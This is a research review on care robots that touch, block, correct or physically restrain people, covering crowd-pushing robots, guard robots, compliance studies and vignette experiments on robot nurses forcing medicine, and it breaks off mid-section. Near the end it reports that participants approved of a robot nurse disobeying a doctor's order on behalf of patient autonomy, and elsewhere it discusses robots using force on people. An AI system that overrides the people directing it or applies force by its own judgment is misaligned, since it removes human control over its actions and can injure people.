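The closest experiments to a care robot stopping someone it does not work for come from Waseda University in Tokyo, where engineers wanted robots to get through crowds. A robot that must never touch anyone gets stuck when people fill a corridor. Robots are usually made to give way. In *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (Sorokoletova and Iocchi, 2024), a simulated hospital robot that meets someone in a narrow passage backs up slowly until it finds room, then waits for them to pass. Waseda's robots instead press on the person in the way. *Research on Active Coordination Technology for Human Symbiotic Robot* (Sugano, 2018) describes a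 five-year programme that covered light contact to signal the robot's intended action and strong contact to make people move.

*An investigation into the social acceptance of using contact* (Shrestha, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which a mobile robot touched 44 people who were blocking its path and were unaware of it. Participants generally did not find the contact uncomfortable, and did not object to it if it seemed necessary. Experience with robots made no significant difference. A spoken warning made the touch much more acceptable, the opposite of the result in Atlanta.

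The two results are compatible if a warning mainly helps people who can't see the robot coming. The students Cody touched were looking at its arm, but without a warning, the people in Tokyo had no sign that anything was about to touch them. A care robot should therefore speak before it touches someone from behind, and preferably have spoken earlier too, so that its voice doesn't startle them.

Sugano's 2020 report on later work, *知能ロボットと人間との相互誘導に関する研究*, explains how the robot decides whether to push:

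1. **Measuring the gap.** If the gap is more than 1.3 times the robot's own width, it drives through without contact. If the gap is narrower than that but still wide enough for the robot, it goes through with its arm ready to absorb a bump. It pushes only if it can't fit.
2. **Choosing the spot.** It pushes only people who are facing away from it, on the back or shoulder. It avoids the chest and belly because people dislike contact there.
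3. **Pushing.** The arm moves slowly and stops as soon as the person starts to move.
4. **Giving up.** If the force passes 25 N, the robot breaks off the contact because the person might fall.

To plan the pushes, the team measured how far a 10 N push moved people standing at various angles, and found distances from zero to 6.1 cm. Such a push hardly clears a path by itself, so it presumably works mainly because people notice the robot and step aside. People found the robot's passing slightly more unnatural and unpleasant when it pushed, but not much more frightening. Sugano doesn't report the number of participants, so these comparisons carry little weight. Being moved 6 cm may also be enough to make a frail resident stumble.

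The Waseda researchers also tried the idea in a corridor with 11 male engineering students. In one test, a student stood talking to an experimenter while loud noise drowned out the robot. A robot that only waited never got through, but when the robot touched the student, he always noticed and made way. The students felt slightly better about the robot that touched them than the one that waited. The researchers think this was because the students realised they had been in its way and felt apologetic.

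This explanation limits what the Waseda results imply for enforcement. Stepping aside took the students a second or two, and they had no reason to refuse. In Case C, the visitor wants to stay with a relative after visiting hours and may think the rule is unfair. A robot that blocks people is unlikely to make them apologetic in the way that being in a robot's path does.

The robots also never had to overcome a refusal. In a later version of the Waseda software, the robot first signals by changing its path, then speaks, then touches. If the touch fails, it takes another route. A delivery robot can usually do that, but rerouting doesn't help a robot that is guarding a stairwell. Waseda University's *Collaborative movement Group* is still developing robots that use an arm or a voice to get through crowded places such as stations.

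### When a robot gets in someone's way

People seem fairly tolerant of robots that enter their personal space, and forgive them more readily than they forgive a person who does the same. Much of the discomfort people feel near a moving robot comes from not being able to predict its path, so a robot can reduce the annoyance by signalling what it is about to do.

One advantage of a head-on approach is that the person can see the robot coming. But to block someone from the front, the robot has to react to every step they take. If a resident tries to go round it on the left and then on the right, the robot must keep changing direction, which makes it hard to predict at close range. A robot that parks in front of the stairs before the resident arrives would probably be less disturbing than one that hurries to cut them off.

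People's reactions to a robot depend on the social setting as well as the distance. In the Waseda corridor, one robot drove between two people who were talking, because the gap there was widest. The students disliked this much more than when it took a narrower route behind them. The same robot might therefore offend a family by placing itself between a visitor and the bed, even without touching anyone.

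The robots in these experiments were all travelling to a destination. Evidence on robots that deliberately block people is much harder to find, although blocking is probably the first physical measure a care home would want to use.

### Older adults who take a robot's arm

A newer study, *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, July 2026), tested contact with people closer in age to care-home residents. Twenty-four people aged 68 to 88 walked along a hospital corridor in Heidelberg with TIAGo Pro, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base. Each person walked 10 metres out and back twice in each of four conditions: beside the robot without contact, holding its wrist, linking arms with it, and resting a forearm on its forearm. An experimenter walked behind and operated the robot remotely.

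| Condition | Typical force (N) | Felt safe (out of 5) | Overall rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | – | 4.8 | 8.6 |
| Holding the robot's wrist | 9.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Linking arms | 5.9 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Resting forearm on forearm | 14.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Leven and colleagues conclude that older adults prefer gentle, stable touch to guidance without contact. The overall ratings support this only weakly, though some participants said they preferred contact. Resting a forearm on the robot scored slightly higher than no contact, holding its wrist scored slightly lower, and they report no significance test for these ratings. Sweat-gland activity suggested slightly more stress during two of the three kinds of contact, but the robot's warm surface may have affected the sensors.

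The clearest result is that people disliked linking arms. Besides the ratings, the researchers measured how far each person stood from the robot, on a scale from 0 (as close as the type of contact allowed) to 1 (as far away as it allowed). People stood near the middle of the range in the other conditions, but at about 0.7 when linking arms. Leven and colleagues interpret this as lower trust. Linking arms may simply have been uncomfortable, since participants found the robot's arm too rigid and several did not know where to put their own. Some pretended to link arms without fully touching the robot.

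Either explanation is a problem for a care robot. Linking arms left people the least room to move, so it was the condition closest to being held. If healthy volunteers edge away from a stiff arm they have agreed to take, a resident who did not agree would probably like it even less. Padding and joints that give way more easily might help.

In all three contact conditions, the robot asked for contact and waited for the person to begin it. This is evidence for offering the resident in Case D an arm to take or ignore at the top of the stairs, but much weaker evidence about a robot that takes the resident's arm. All the participants could walk well and had no cognitive impairment. In an earlier nursing-home study that Leven and colleagues cite, only one of four residents chose to touch the robot.

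The forces were also low. The highest in Heidelberg was about 20 N, and Waseda's robot yielded at 25 N, a third of what a seated person can pull with one arm. So no participant in Atlanta, Tokyo or Heidelberg felt anything like the force of a robot that does not let go.

### A prototype that pushes people away

One recent robot is meant to refuse contact with people. Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach*, programmed a small robot arm to react when someone comes too close. Ten times a second, a distance sensor updates a number that the designers call dislike:

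s_t = n_t + c · s_{t−1}

Here n_t is the dislike added by the person's current distance, s_t is the running total, and c is the share of the old total that remains at each step. When the total crosses a threshold, the arm withdraws, pushes the person away or makes a striking motion, depending on how dominant a personality its designers gave it.

In one worked example, a friend holds a hand 30 cm away, which adds 0.25 at each step. With c at 0.7 and a threshold of 0.75, the total crosses the threshold on the seventh step, after 0.7 seconds. An acquaintance at the same distance adds 0.56 at each step, but the threshold for acquaintances is 2.0 and the total levels off below 1.9, so the arm never reacts. The designers chose these settings because they think it is easier to show dislike openly to a friend.

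Yonezawa and colleagues did not test the arm on anyone, so they have no evidence of how people would react, whether people would understand the gesture, or how hard the arm would push. They also say that the constants still need validation. The sensor measures only distance, so the arm would respond the same way to a resident reaching out for help as to one about to hit the robot. A human operator must tell the system beforehand whether the person is a friend or a stranger.

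The designers recognise some of the dangers. They want any push to be painless and want users to know about the behaviour in advance, but visitors to a care home often would not know about it.

### Consent and the experiment that nobody can run

The people in these experiments had volunteered. In Heidelberg, they knew that they could withdraw at any time. In Atlanta, the researchers read out the risks and kept a stop button ready, but the students agreed to take part without being told that Cody would touch them.

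Legal categories of consent help show how far this is from enforcement. Sarathy and colleagues distinguish actual consent from presumed consent, which covers people who would have agreed if asked. The most extreme kind is constructive consent, which the law can attribute to someone who is openly objecting. Their example is a police officer keeping a driver at the scene of an accident.

The walkers in Heidelberg gave actual consent, while the researchers in Atlanta relied on something closer to presumed consent for the first touch. A robot that holds an objecting visitor could rely only on constructive consent, if the law allowed it at all, and none of these experiments tested such a touch.

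People who let a robot touch them may do so reluctantly. All 56 students let the robot Cody touch them a second time, which Chen and colleagues consider notable. But the students were lying in a bed with sensors on their fingers, and one said she had worried about doing something wrong because she had been told not to move. Residents who depend on a care home have more reason than these students not to object.

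Volunteers also differ from third parties, because a hospital can't select its visitors the way these studies selected participants. The Atlanta recruitment notices mentioned a robot, so people who dislike robots probably stayed away. The Heidelberg team recruited from lists of people interested in research.

The decisive experiment would have a robot hold someone who wants to leave and observe what happens when it does not let go. Research ethics normally requires that participants can withdraw at any moment, so the researcher would have to release anyone who said "stop", and the experiment would end just when the hold became involuntary. Asking participants to waive this right in advance would not solve the problem, because they could still withdraw their consent to the hold. Testing people with dementia would be even harder to justify, since many could not consent at all.

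Safer experiments could answer parts of the question. Researchers could begin with a person in the robot's place, as Uno, Nohisa and colleagues did in *Modeling of Human Trajectory Tendency through Contact for Human-Robot Collaborative Movement* (2015). They studied how people move when touched, and then tested the robot. Using a person removes the risk of a mechanical fault while researchers find out which touches upset people, but it can't show whether people would react differently to the same touch from a machine.

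Researchers could also have a robot hold volunteers who have agreed to it, and give them a switch that opens the robot's hand. A small bonus for reaching the door within a minute would give the volunteers a reason to leave, and the researchers could record how hard they pull and when they press the switch. Volunteers could also pretend to be in distress, for example by saying they can't breathe, to test whether the robot lets go by itself. The volunteers would be less frightened than someone with no switch, so the results would probably understate how bad a real hold feels. Experiments with spoken orders and with stories about robots using force avoid the physical risk, but they measure obedience and opinion instead of reactions to a grip.

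Blocking is easier to study safely than touching. A robot could stand in one of two open doorways and ask people to use the other, while observers count how many turn round, squeeze past or push it. The second door would stay open, so nobody would be confined. Researchers could vary whether the robot gives a reason, whether it moves to stay in front of people, and whether a nurse is in sight. They could start with healthy adults and then invite older people who walk less steadily, with someone beside them in case they stumble.

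## Experiments in which robots give orders and correct rule-breakers

Under most of the legal defences and hospital rules, a care home that lets its robot hold someone will have to show that nothing gentler would have worked. If people nearly always do what a robot tells them, a home will rarely need the robot to hold anyone.

Experiments on this question measure compliance, which is whether people do what the robot says, and acceptance, which is whether they think it was right to say or do it. Whether force was necessary depends only on compliance, which can differ from acceptance. A visitor may leave when told to and then complain to the manager, or may praise the robot and stay.

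### A guard robot at a children's event

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial in Japan. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that managed the queue for a train ride at a children's amusement event for ten days in 2022. The robot, Robovie, is 120 cm tall and has a humanlike upper body on wheels. It worked for about 26 hours in total and served 2,486 visitors.

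The researchers copied human guards because people generally do what a guard asks. They first interviewed three experienced guards, who said they ask politely but firmly, since people may ignore a request that sounds too soft. The guards also give a reason, such as leaving room for others to walk past. Visitors who hear the request as an order might complain to the management.

The researchers then filmed a professional guard and four novices showing people to the end of a queue. The professional stood within a metre of the last person, nodded to each newcomer, stepped aside while pointing to the free place, and moved to the new end of the queue. Most of the novices stood further away, and all of them pointed without moving. Robovie imitated the professional and wore a hat and uniform like those of a local security company.

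The robot corrected people who left a gap in the queue or stood around in the queue area without lining up. It did so as follows:

1. **Detecting.** A laser scanner tracks everyone nearby, and the software flags anyone who seems to be breaking one of the two rules.
2. **Checking.** A human operator in another room confirms or rejects the flag.
3. **Asking.** The robot comes within 1.2 m of the person and says "Could you please move forward?" or "Excuse me, please queue up along the chain."
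4. **Thanking.** If the person complies, the robot bows.
5. **Repeating.** If not, it asks again, up to three times in all, and then gives up.

In 52 of 54 valid cases (96%), people did what the robot asked, most of them at the first request. Nobody argued with the robot or became aggressive, and several people laughed. In the other two cases, staff had to step in. In one of these, a mother sitting on the ground with her two children ignored three requests, then joined the queue as a staff member walked up to her.

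The software flagged 101 incidents, and the operator rejected 39 of them as false. Without the operator, those 39 corrections would have gone to people who had done nothing wrong. Someone wrongly asked to move forward is briefly embarrassed, but if a robot that holds people made errors at the same rate, about two in five of its holds would be unjustified.

Edirisinghe (2024), in *Design of Moral Interactions for Service Robots in Public Environments*, treats mistaken corrections as errors to eliminate completely. Interviews with shop staff led to three design principles for an earlier robot that corrected customers: it should make a friendly impression, ask politely and never correct anyone by mistake. Many customers and staff liked that robot during a 13-day trial, though a few customers would have preferred a human to correct them.

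Most visitors to the children's event liked the guard robot too. Of 87 interviewed, 60 had a positive impression and six a negative one. Among 73 whom the robot had not corrected, 66 said they would obey it if it did. Forty-three thought a correction would be easier to accept from a robot than from a person, mainly because it would be less offensive or carry no emotion.

The robot had corrected only six of the people interviewed. All six obeyed, four of them because they realised they had made a mistake. But only two found the robot easier to accept than a person, and one felt pressured and rather scared because he couldn't predict what it would say next. Six people are too few to establish much, but people who only imagine a robot correcting them may be too optimistic about how it feels.

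Some visitors would also have complied without accepting the robot's right to correct them. One mother said she would follow its instructions in front of her children, but that being instructed by it would annoy her if she were single. Edirisinghe and colleagues think many parents complied to set an example. The trial at the event included neither a human guard nor a robot without a uniform, so it can't show how much the uniform helped or whether a person would have done better.

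Other robots have had less success. Edirisinghe and colleagues cite a trial by Mizumaru and colleagues in which a robot approached pedestrians who were using smartphones while walking. More of them complied when the robot approached like a guard than when it approached in a friendly way, but a noticeable share still ignored it.

### A robot in front of an exit

Agrawal and Williams (2017), in *Robot authority and human obedience*, stationed a robot as a security guard in a building open to the public. They concluded that whether people obeyed the robot did not depend significantly on how aggressive they found it. People who disobeyed found the robot less safe and less human-like than people who obeyed did, but more responsive.

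A trial with a PR2, a large two-armed research robot on wheels, provides the numbers. Its design was so similar that it may be the same experiment. On two Sunday afternoons, the PR2 stood in front of one exit of a public building, partly blocking the door and the button that opened it. It told people that the exit was closed and that they should use the other one, 30 m away. The door actually worked, and people had room to walk round the robot to reach it.

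In the milder version, the robot spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) used the other door. In the more forceful version, it had no sign. If someone kept walking toward it, it raised its torso and spread its arms, moving faster when they approached faster. In this version, 29 of 48 people (60%) complied. People rated the forceful robot as more aggressive on average (2.35 versus 1.73 on a five-point scale).

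There is no indication that the robot's threatening gesture of spreading its arms helped, but there is also too little evidence to conclude that it made the robot less effective. The difference in compliance could be due to chance, and the missing sign may explain part of it. The researchers also ran the milder version first on both days instead of assigning people to a version at random.

The trial also provides some of the scarce evidence on robots that stand in people's way. Nineteen people went past a large robot, a PR2, that had its arms out, to avoid a 30 m walk. For safety, the robot stopped moving its arms when anyone came close, so it never tried to stop them physically. A care robot that keeps well within the contact-force limits would be similarly limited, and a home should not expect the robot's body alone to keep a healthy visitor out of a room.

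### A robot that only watches

Human guards often prevent rule-breaking without saying anything. *Let's Be Honest* (Forlizzi, Saensuksopa et al., 2016) tested whether a robot could do the same. The researchers left a tray of sweets on a table in a student common area, with a sign saying "Reserved". In some sessions, nobody watched the table. In others, a person sat silently beside it, reading or studying. In the rest, a silent robot with an animated face stood there, swaying slightly and looking around at random.

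The table shows how many people took a snack, out of those who looked at the setup.

| Observer | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 of 28 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 58 | 9 of 106 (8%) |
| Person | 1 of 29 | 0 of 28 | 1 of 38 | 2 of 95 (2%) |
| Robot | 0 of 61 | 2 of 56 | 13 of 102 | 15 of 219 (7%) |

Forlizzi and colleagues conclude that the robot did not deter people from taking snacks, but this conclusion depends almost entirely on the third session. In the first two, people took snacks in front of the robot about as rarely as in front of a person. Some people took a snack after seeing someone else do it, so one student may have prompted others. Because so few people took snacks, the researchers reported no significance tests.

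People's words and actions near the robot are more informative than the totals. Some suspected that it was monitoring them and took a snack anyway. One student told a friend to turn the robot round so that he could take a cookie, and the friend did. Others asked the robot for permission. They seem to have been testing whether anything would happen, and nothing did. If the robot had answered "sorry, those are reserved", the result might have been different.

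Edirisinghe tested a robot in a hat shop that made friendly remarks about what customers were doing so that they would feel noticed. After 11 days, it was still unclear whether this prevented any misbehaviour. A care home therefore shouldn't count a robot's presence in the room as an attempt to enforce a rule, and should have the robot speak.

### Asking, ordering and claiming authority

*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) compared a polite request with an order. In the online study, 335 people watched videos of a humanoid delivery robot arriving at a lift too small for it and the viewer to share, and were asked to imagine that they were in a hurry and carrying heavy shopping. The robot said either "Would you please let me go first?" or "Let me go first!", and added that the food would get cold. Anyone who gave way had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

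Beforehand, participants read a short text that described the robot either as giving priority to humans or as dominant and not always giving them priority. The table shows how many participants intended to let the robot go first.

| What people expected, and what the robot did | Polite request | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Expected it to wait, and it waited | 68% | 50% |
| Expected it to go first, and it did | 83% | 65% |
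| Expected it to wait, but it went first | 62% | 56% |

People were clearly more accepting of the polite robot. They also trusted it more and felt less reactance, the urge to resist when something seems to threaten one's freedom. Politeness probably improves compliance too, although Babel and colleagues conclude that it did not, because the difference was not statistically significant in any of the three rows. They tested each row separately, but the polite request did better in all of them. Taken together, about 71% of people would have given way to the request and 57% to the order. By a rough calculation, chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large with so many participants.

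In an earlier round, the robot asked for nothing. People who expected it to wait accepted it less if it went in first, but were just as willing to give way. Participants had said what they would do before they saw what the robot did, so its behaviour in that round could not have affected their answer. The result therefore doesn't show that compliance is separate from acceptance.

When the robot went in first, people who had refused to wait accepted it much less than people who had agreed to, and a polite request did not eliminate the difference. This result is more relevant to physical enforcement because the robot got its way without their compliance, as it would if it enforced a rule physically. People who refuse robots may also dislike them more to begin with, so overriding the refusal may not explain the whole difference.

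Participants also said they would give way more readily to a human courier who behaved the same way. For example, when a robot they expected to wait gave them an order, 50% to 56% said they would give way, compared with 72% to 76% for a human. However, they saw the robot on video and only imagined the human. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) compared a human and a robot experimenter in an experiment, and people obeyed the robot less.

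A robot that claims to be in charge may be less persuasive than one that offers help. In Saunderson and Nejat (2021), *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, a humanoid robot called Pepper tried to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks. Pepper ran the experiment alone for half of the 32 participants and helped Saunderson, who was in charge, for the other half. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, the helper was about 60% persuasive for both men and women, but the robot in charge persuaded only about 25% of men and 45% of women.

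This seems to conflict with the success of the uniformed robot in Japan. One explanation is that Pepper asked people to accept its answer over their own, and being in charge did not make it better at puzzles, whereas Robovie asked people to follow a rule that most already accepted, and its uniform made clear why it was asking. Event staff were also nearby. Saunderson suggests that people did not see Pepper as a legitimate authority. A care robot might avoid this problem by referring to a person who is one, for instance by saying that the nurse in charge has asked visitors to leave by eight.

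A robot's height may also affect how willing people are to do what it asks. In *A Matter of Height* (Faber, Grishko and colleagues, 2025), a robotic table approached 44 students who thought their experiment was over, and a tablet on top invited them to answer 300 more questions. Students answered 132.9 questions on average when the table was 95 cm high and 80.6 when it was 132 cm high, and they felt more discomfort with the taller table. Both differences are right at the threshold of statistical significance, and the students were doing the robot a favour, not obeying a rule. If the effect is real, a robot as tall as Unitree's 182 cm H2 may be better than a shorter one at holding people but worse at persuading them.

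### What to do after a refusal

Asking again is the simplest response, and it worked on some visitors in Japan who had ignored the first request. Edirisinghe and colleagues limited the robot to three attempts. A limit also makes sense in a care home, because a visitor who has heard the same sentence three times has presumably understood it.

Little evidence supports making a robot more threatening. The PR2's raised torso and spread arms did not visibly help, and orders did no better than polite requests in the lift study. Saunderson and Nejat found that Pepper was more persuasive when it offered money for right answers than when it took money away for wrong ones. According to the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, participants did the tasks with rewards first and penalties second, so they may have trusted themselves more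 by the second round.

A robot can also escalate by showing urgency. Faber and colleagues cite a study by Moshkina in which people responded earlier and faster to a robot's request to evacuate when its movements expressed nervousness and fear. This could help in Case A, where a visitor lights a cigarette beside an oxygen supply. A robot that pretends to be frightened misleads people, but the danger in Case A is real, and the visitor would probably accept being misled about the robot's feelings if it helped them avoid being burned.

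The robot's remaining option is to call a person. In the Japanese trial, staff dealt with both groups that ignored the robot. The mother on the ground got up before the staff member reached her, so part of the effect may come from seeing a human approach. This is another reason for the robot to call staff when it makes its first request, rather than after three failed attempts.

If nobody can come, a nurse could speak through the robot, and people might then respond to the nurse's authority. The best design for this may differ from the best design for a robot that makes its own requests. Faber and colleagues mention an experiment by Rae and colleagues in which people on a video call felt more dominant when the robot showing the other person was shorter than they were. A short robot may therefore be better at making its own requests but worse at passing on a nurse's.

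Robovie spent about 31 minutes on 62 corrections, or half a minute each. That is no problem in Case C, where a visitor stays after visiting hours. It may be too slow for a lit cigarette beside oxygen, where the robot has time for only one short sentence. In Case B, where a visitor is about to strike a resident, the blow would land before the robot had asked three times.

### Low stakes and missing groups

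People gave up very little by following the rules in these experiments. They had to take a few steps forward, walk 30 m, wait half a minute or go without a free cookie. Edirisinghe and colleagues note that reactance grows with how much a person wants to do the forbidden thing. Most people in their queue had broken the rule by accident and only needed a reminder, but a reminder would probably not be enough for a visitor who knows the rule and wants to stay with a dying parent.

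Novelty probably both helped and hurt the robots. Families in Japan photographed Robovie with their children, and people may find it hard to resent a request from a new and charming machine. Residents who hear the same request every evening for a year may stop noticing it. On the other hand, the students with the cookies seemed to misbehave partly to see what the robot would do, and that curiosity would presumably wear off.

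The experiments included few of the people who cause the most trouble in hospitals. Few if any participants were hostile, and the researchers did not set out to test people who were drunk, in withdrawal or confused. Even the children at the event often did not follow Robovie's requests until a parent explained them. A resident with dementia may likewise need a familiar carer to repeat what the robot said, and may have forgotten it by the time they reach the stairs. The 96% compliance rate is therefore almost no guide to Case D, where such a resident heads for an unguarded stairwell.

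Speech may be able to do more than the experiments suggest, because the PR2 told people that the exit was closed but not why. A care robot can often give a reason that matters to the person. Someone who lights a cigarette without noticing the oxygen supply has made an honest mistake, like most of the people in the Japanese queue, but has a much better reason than they did to correct it. A home would find it very hard to justify a robot that took the cigarette without speaking first, unless there was no time.

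A care home can still argue necessity in an individual case even if most visitors comply with its robot. If 96 visitors in 100 do what the robot asks, the robot must ask before it uses force, but asking has failed with the other four. The home must still show that the danger was serious enough and that staff could not have arrived in time. In Case C the home could not show serious enough danger, because a visitor who refuses to leave three times is no more dangerous than one who refuses once.

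### When people obey too readily

Obedience to robots can also be a problem. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* describes experiments in which about half of the participants kept working on a tedious task at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. They were free to leave, and the robot kept them there by talking. The robot's body made no detectable difference to whether people obeyed.

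This matters in a care home because a person can be confined without anyone touching them. If a robot tells a resident with mental capacity that they may not go out, and the resident believes it and returns to their room, the home may have imprisoned them just as if the robot had held the door shut. The incident log would not show the confinement, only that the robot made a polite request and the resident cooperated.

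Nejat's experience suggests that cooperation is a poor guide to what older people want. She told Popular Science that when her group takes robots to long-term care homes, hospitals and private homes, older adults comply with all of the robot's requests. Afterwards they usually say they enjoyed it, but the robot is not for them. Nejat suspects that they don't want to admit to needing help, which is plausible for a robot that assists with daily tasks. A resident who obeys a robot's order to stay indoors may have a simpler objection, which staff would discover only by asking.

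## Surveys and story experiments on robots that use force

Even where the law lets a robot hold someone, a care home needs residents and their families to tolerate it. Most evidence on what people would tolerate comes from surveys and vignette experiments, in which people judge short written or filmed stories that differ only in one or two details. The stories cover two quite different uses of force: overriding a patient for the patient's own good, and stopping someone who is attacking another person.

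### Protecting people from themselves

Sharkey and Sharkey accept that carers have a duty to keep people safe, but argue that this duty does not justify every means. Putting everyone in a straitjacket in a padded room would be the surest way to prevent injuries, but it would violate their rights to liberty and to protection from psychological cruelty. How far a carer may go depends on the person's age and health. A carer should take a knife away from a small child and put it out of reach, but even a spoken warning about knives could be inappropriate for someone with dementia who is well enough to live at home.

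To make the same distinctions, a robot would have to guess what people intend. Sharkey and Sharkey give the example of a child who piles up blocks to reach a window handle. A robot might detect only a child playing with blocks and miss the danger that an adult can see. If the robot's makers have it step in whenever it is unsure, it will restrain people far too often.

The best reply is that a robot that never restrains anyone also makes mistakes, and some residents will fall down the stairs as a result. Staff could also decide in advance, resident by resident, what the robot may do, so that it would not have to work out from scratch who needs protection. This reply is convincing for a two-second hold on the top step, where the resident loses little liberty and might otherwise break a hip, but much less so for a robot that turns the same resident back from the garden every afternoon. Each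 intervention takes away little liberty, but together they come close to the imprisonment at home that Sharkey and Sharkey fear.

### Stopping an attack

Cooney and colleagues begin with the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, whose neighbours failed to stop an attack that lasted over half an hour. An attacker chooses the time and usually picks someone weaker. Bystanders have to think of their own safety, and the police tend to arrive too late. A robot already in the building for other work, such as cleaning or nursing, feels no fear, and its owner can have it repaired. Cooney and colleagues suggest that if robots come to match human abilities, they might take on similar responsibilities. In some places the law already obliges bystanders to help.

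They would allow force only against a present or imminent threat that nothing gentler can handle. Intervening must also be likely to cause less harm than staying out, and the robot must be confident enough that it understands the situation and can deal with it. They doubt that a robot will meet all these conditions soon.

They also compare the problem with the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will hit five people unless someone diverts it toward one. In their version, the five are breaking the rules by being there and the one is not, so doing nothing at least spares the innocent person. But if a robot does nothing during an attack, it leaves the innocent person to be harmed. This is a good argument against treating inaction as the morally safe default for a robot.

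Most of the objections, several of which Cooney and colleagues raise, concern mistakes and side effects. A robot has to distinguish an attack from a joke or a play-fight. They cite Peter Asaro, who opposes robots that use violent force on people, partly because ordinary objects can serve as weapons and because people who are deaf, blind or mentally ill need special consideration. People might also be slower to run away if they expect a robot to rescue them. An overprotective robot might make people miserable by keeping them apart to prevent violence.

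Mistakes are the most serious of these problems in a care home because so much ordinary care looks like a struggle. Nurses take hold of residents' arms, physiotherapists bend their legs, and relatives hug them hard. If the robot mistakes a hug for an attack and rushes in, it may start a fight by frightening the relative into hitting it. By the reasoning of Zhu and colleagues, the relative could be justified in doing so.

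Human bystanders misjudge situations too. Cooney and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues, who think designers should first aim for a robot that does better than people in some respects, such as avoiding unlawful acts, since an infallible robot may be impossible. That standard seems fair, but a care home could apply it only if it knew how often its robot and its nurses misjudge such situations.

### Whether a robot should take more risks than a nurse

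A robot can withstand a punch that would injure a nurse, so it seems reasonable to expect it to accept more risk before using force. This is consistent with a finding by Bartneck and Keijsers, reported by Cooney and colleagues, that people consider it more acceptable for a human to fight back than for a robot.

But in Case B, where a visitor is about to strike a resident, the resident may be hit while the robot takes time to make sure. The home should therefore accept almost any risk to the robot, but it has no right to put the resident at more risk just because the defender is a machine.

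A robot's expendability matters mainly because the robot can block a blow with its body instead of gripping the attacker. If it has misjudged the visitor, blocking is rude but much better than grabbing the visitor's arm. A home may still have good reason to keep the robot intact if other residents need it to lift them that night, but this justifies calling staff sooner rather than hitting back.

### A nurse ordered to medicate an unwilling patient

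The fullest evidence on force for a patient's own good comes from Finnish research reported in *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023). The research began in 2017 and 2018 with interviews of 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, in nine homes for older people. An interviewer read them a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on a patient who refuses it, then asked what they thought.

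Most reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control over what happened to them. Many focused on this so much that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Residents who needed the most care objected slightly less, and "supposed they would get used to anything". A care home shouldn't take this as approval, because these residents are the least able to refuse.

The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some thought a human would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Many others said they could at least ask a human nurse for reasons, or that the nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant. Two thirds held the doctor or the programmer responsible for what the robot did. When they imagined a human nurse instead, about half held the nurse responsible.

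The experiments used a similar story, set in 2035. A patient in involuntary treatment refuses medicine. The chief physician has told the nurse that the patient must take it, but the nurse knows it is not absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, the nurse is a woman called Lena or a robot with a similar name, and either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the order. Each participant read one version and rated the nurse's conduct on ten statements, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The score was the average of these ratings, from 1 to 7, with higher scores meaning more approval.

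In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a public library rated the robot nurse that used force 0.97 points lower than the human nurse who did the same. They rated the two about equally when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. Three further experiments tested possible explanations for this gap.

| Participants | What else the story varied | How much lower the robot scored for using force |
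|---|---|---|
| 135 library visitors | Nothing | 0.97 |
| 981 people online | Competent nurse | 0.58 |
| | Incompetent nurse | 0.68 |
| 267 library visitors | Patient's health unchanged the next day | 0.56 |
| | Patient dead the next day | 0.70 |
| 500 people online | Order from a human or an AI doctor | About 0.7 on average |

Laakasuo and colleagues give a figure of 1.44 for the last experiment, but their test statistics make sense only if this is the sum of the gaps for the human and the AI doctor. They also report 2,150 participants, while the four analyses cover 1,883. Neither discrepancy changes the pattern. A gap of 0.6 or 0.7 is a moderate effect, somewhat more than half a standard deviation. By another measure, the extra penalty for a robot that used force explained 2% to 6% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained.

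**Competence.** The second experiment tested whether people rated the robot lower because they expect robots to be bad nurses. It described the nurse either as precise and praised by colleagues or as constantly making mistakes. People preferred competent nurses of both kinds, but the robot still scored lower than the human for using force. Better engineering alone may therefore not make people as comfortable with a robot's force as with a human nurse's. People also wanted an incompetent human nurse to obey the doctor, and rated her 0.35 points higher when she forced the medicine than when she refused. They did not rate an incompetent robot higher for obeying.

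The third experiment tested whether the outcome affects people's judgments. In half the stories, the patient died the next day of a sudden illness with no link to the medicine. People rated every nurse lower in those stories, a bias that philosophers call moral luck, but they still rated the robot below the human. According to the University of Helsinki's *Can robots have morals?*, people held the human nurse more responsible than the robot for the patient's fate. So people approve of the robot's force less but also blame the robot less, and some of the blame a human nurse would have received may fall on nobody. A care home that uses a robot should not benefit from the reduced blame.

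In the last experiment, the order came from either a human doctor or an AI doctor. Using an AI doctor did not widen the gap. Participants approved more of disobedience when the doctor was an AI, and most of all when a robot nurse disobeyed an AI doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people sometimes want robots to disregard orders when a principle such as a patient's autonomy is at stake. The design can't show whether people value the disobedience itself, because the nurse who respected the patient always disobeyed the doctor too.

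The wording of the stories may also have made the robot look worse. The human nurse, relying on experience, "decides" to force the medicine, while the robot, relying on a database, "calculates" that this is better. Some of the gap could be a reaction to the colder description of the robot, and a fairer test would have used the same verb for both. The stories also don't describe the force, so some readers may have pictured a robot pinning the patient down, and others a robot standing over the bed until the patient gave in.

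### When the nurse insists but does not use force

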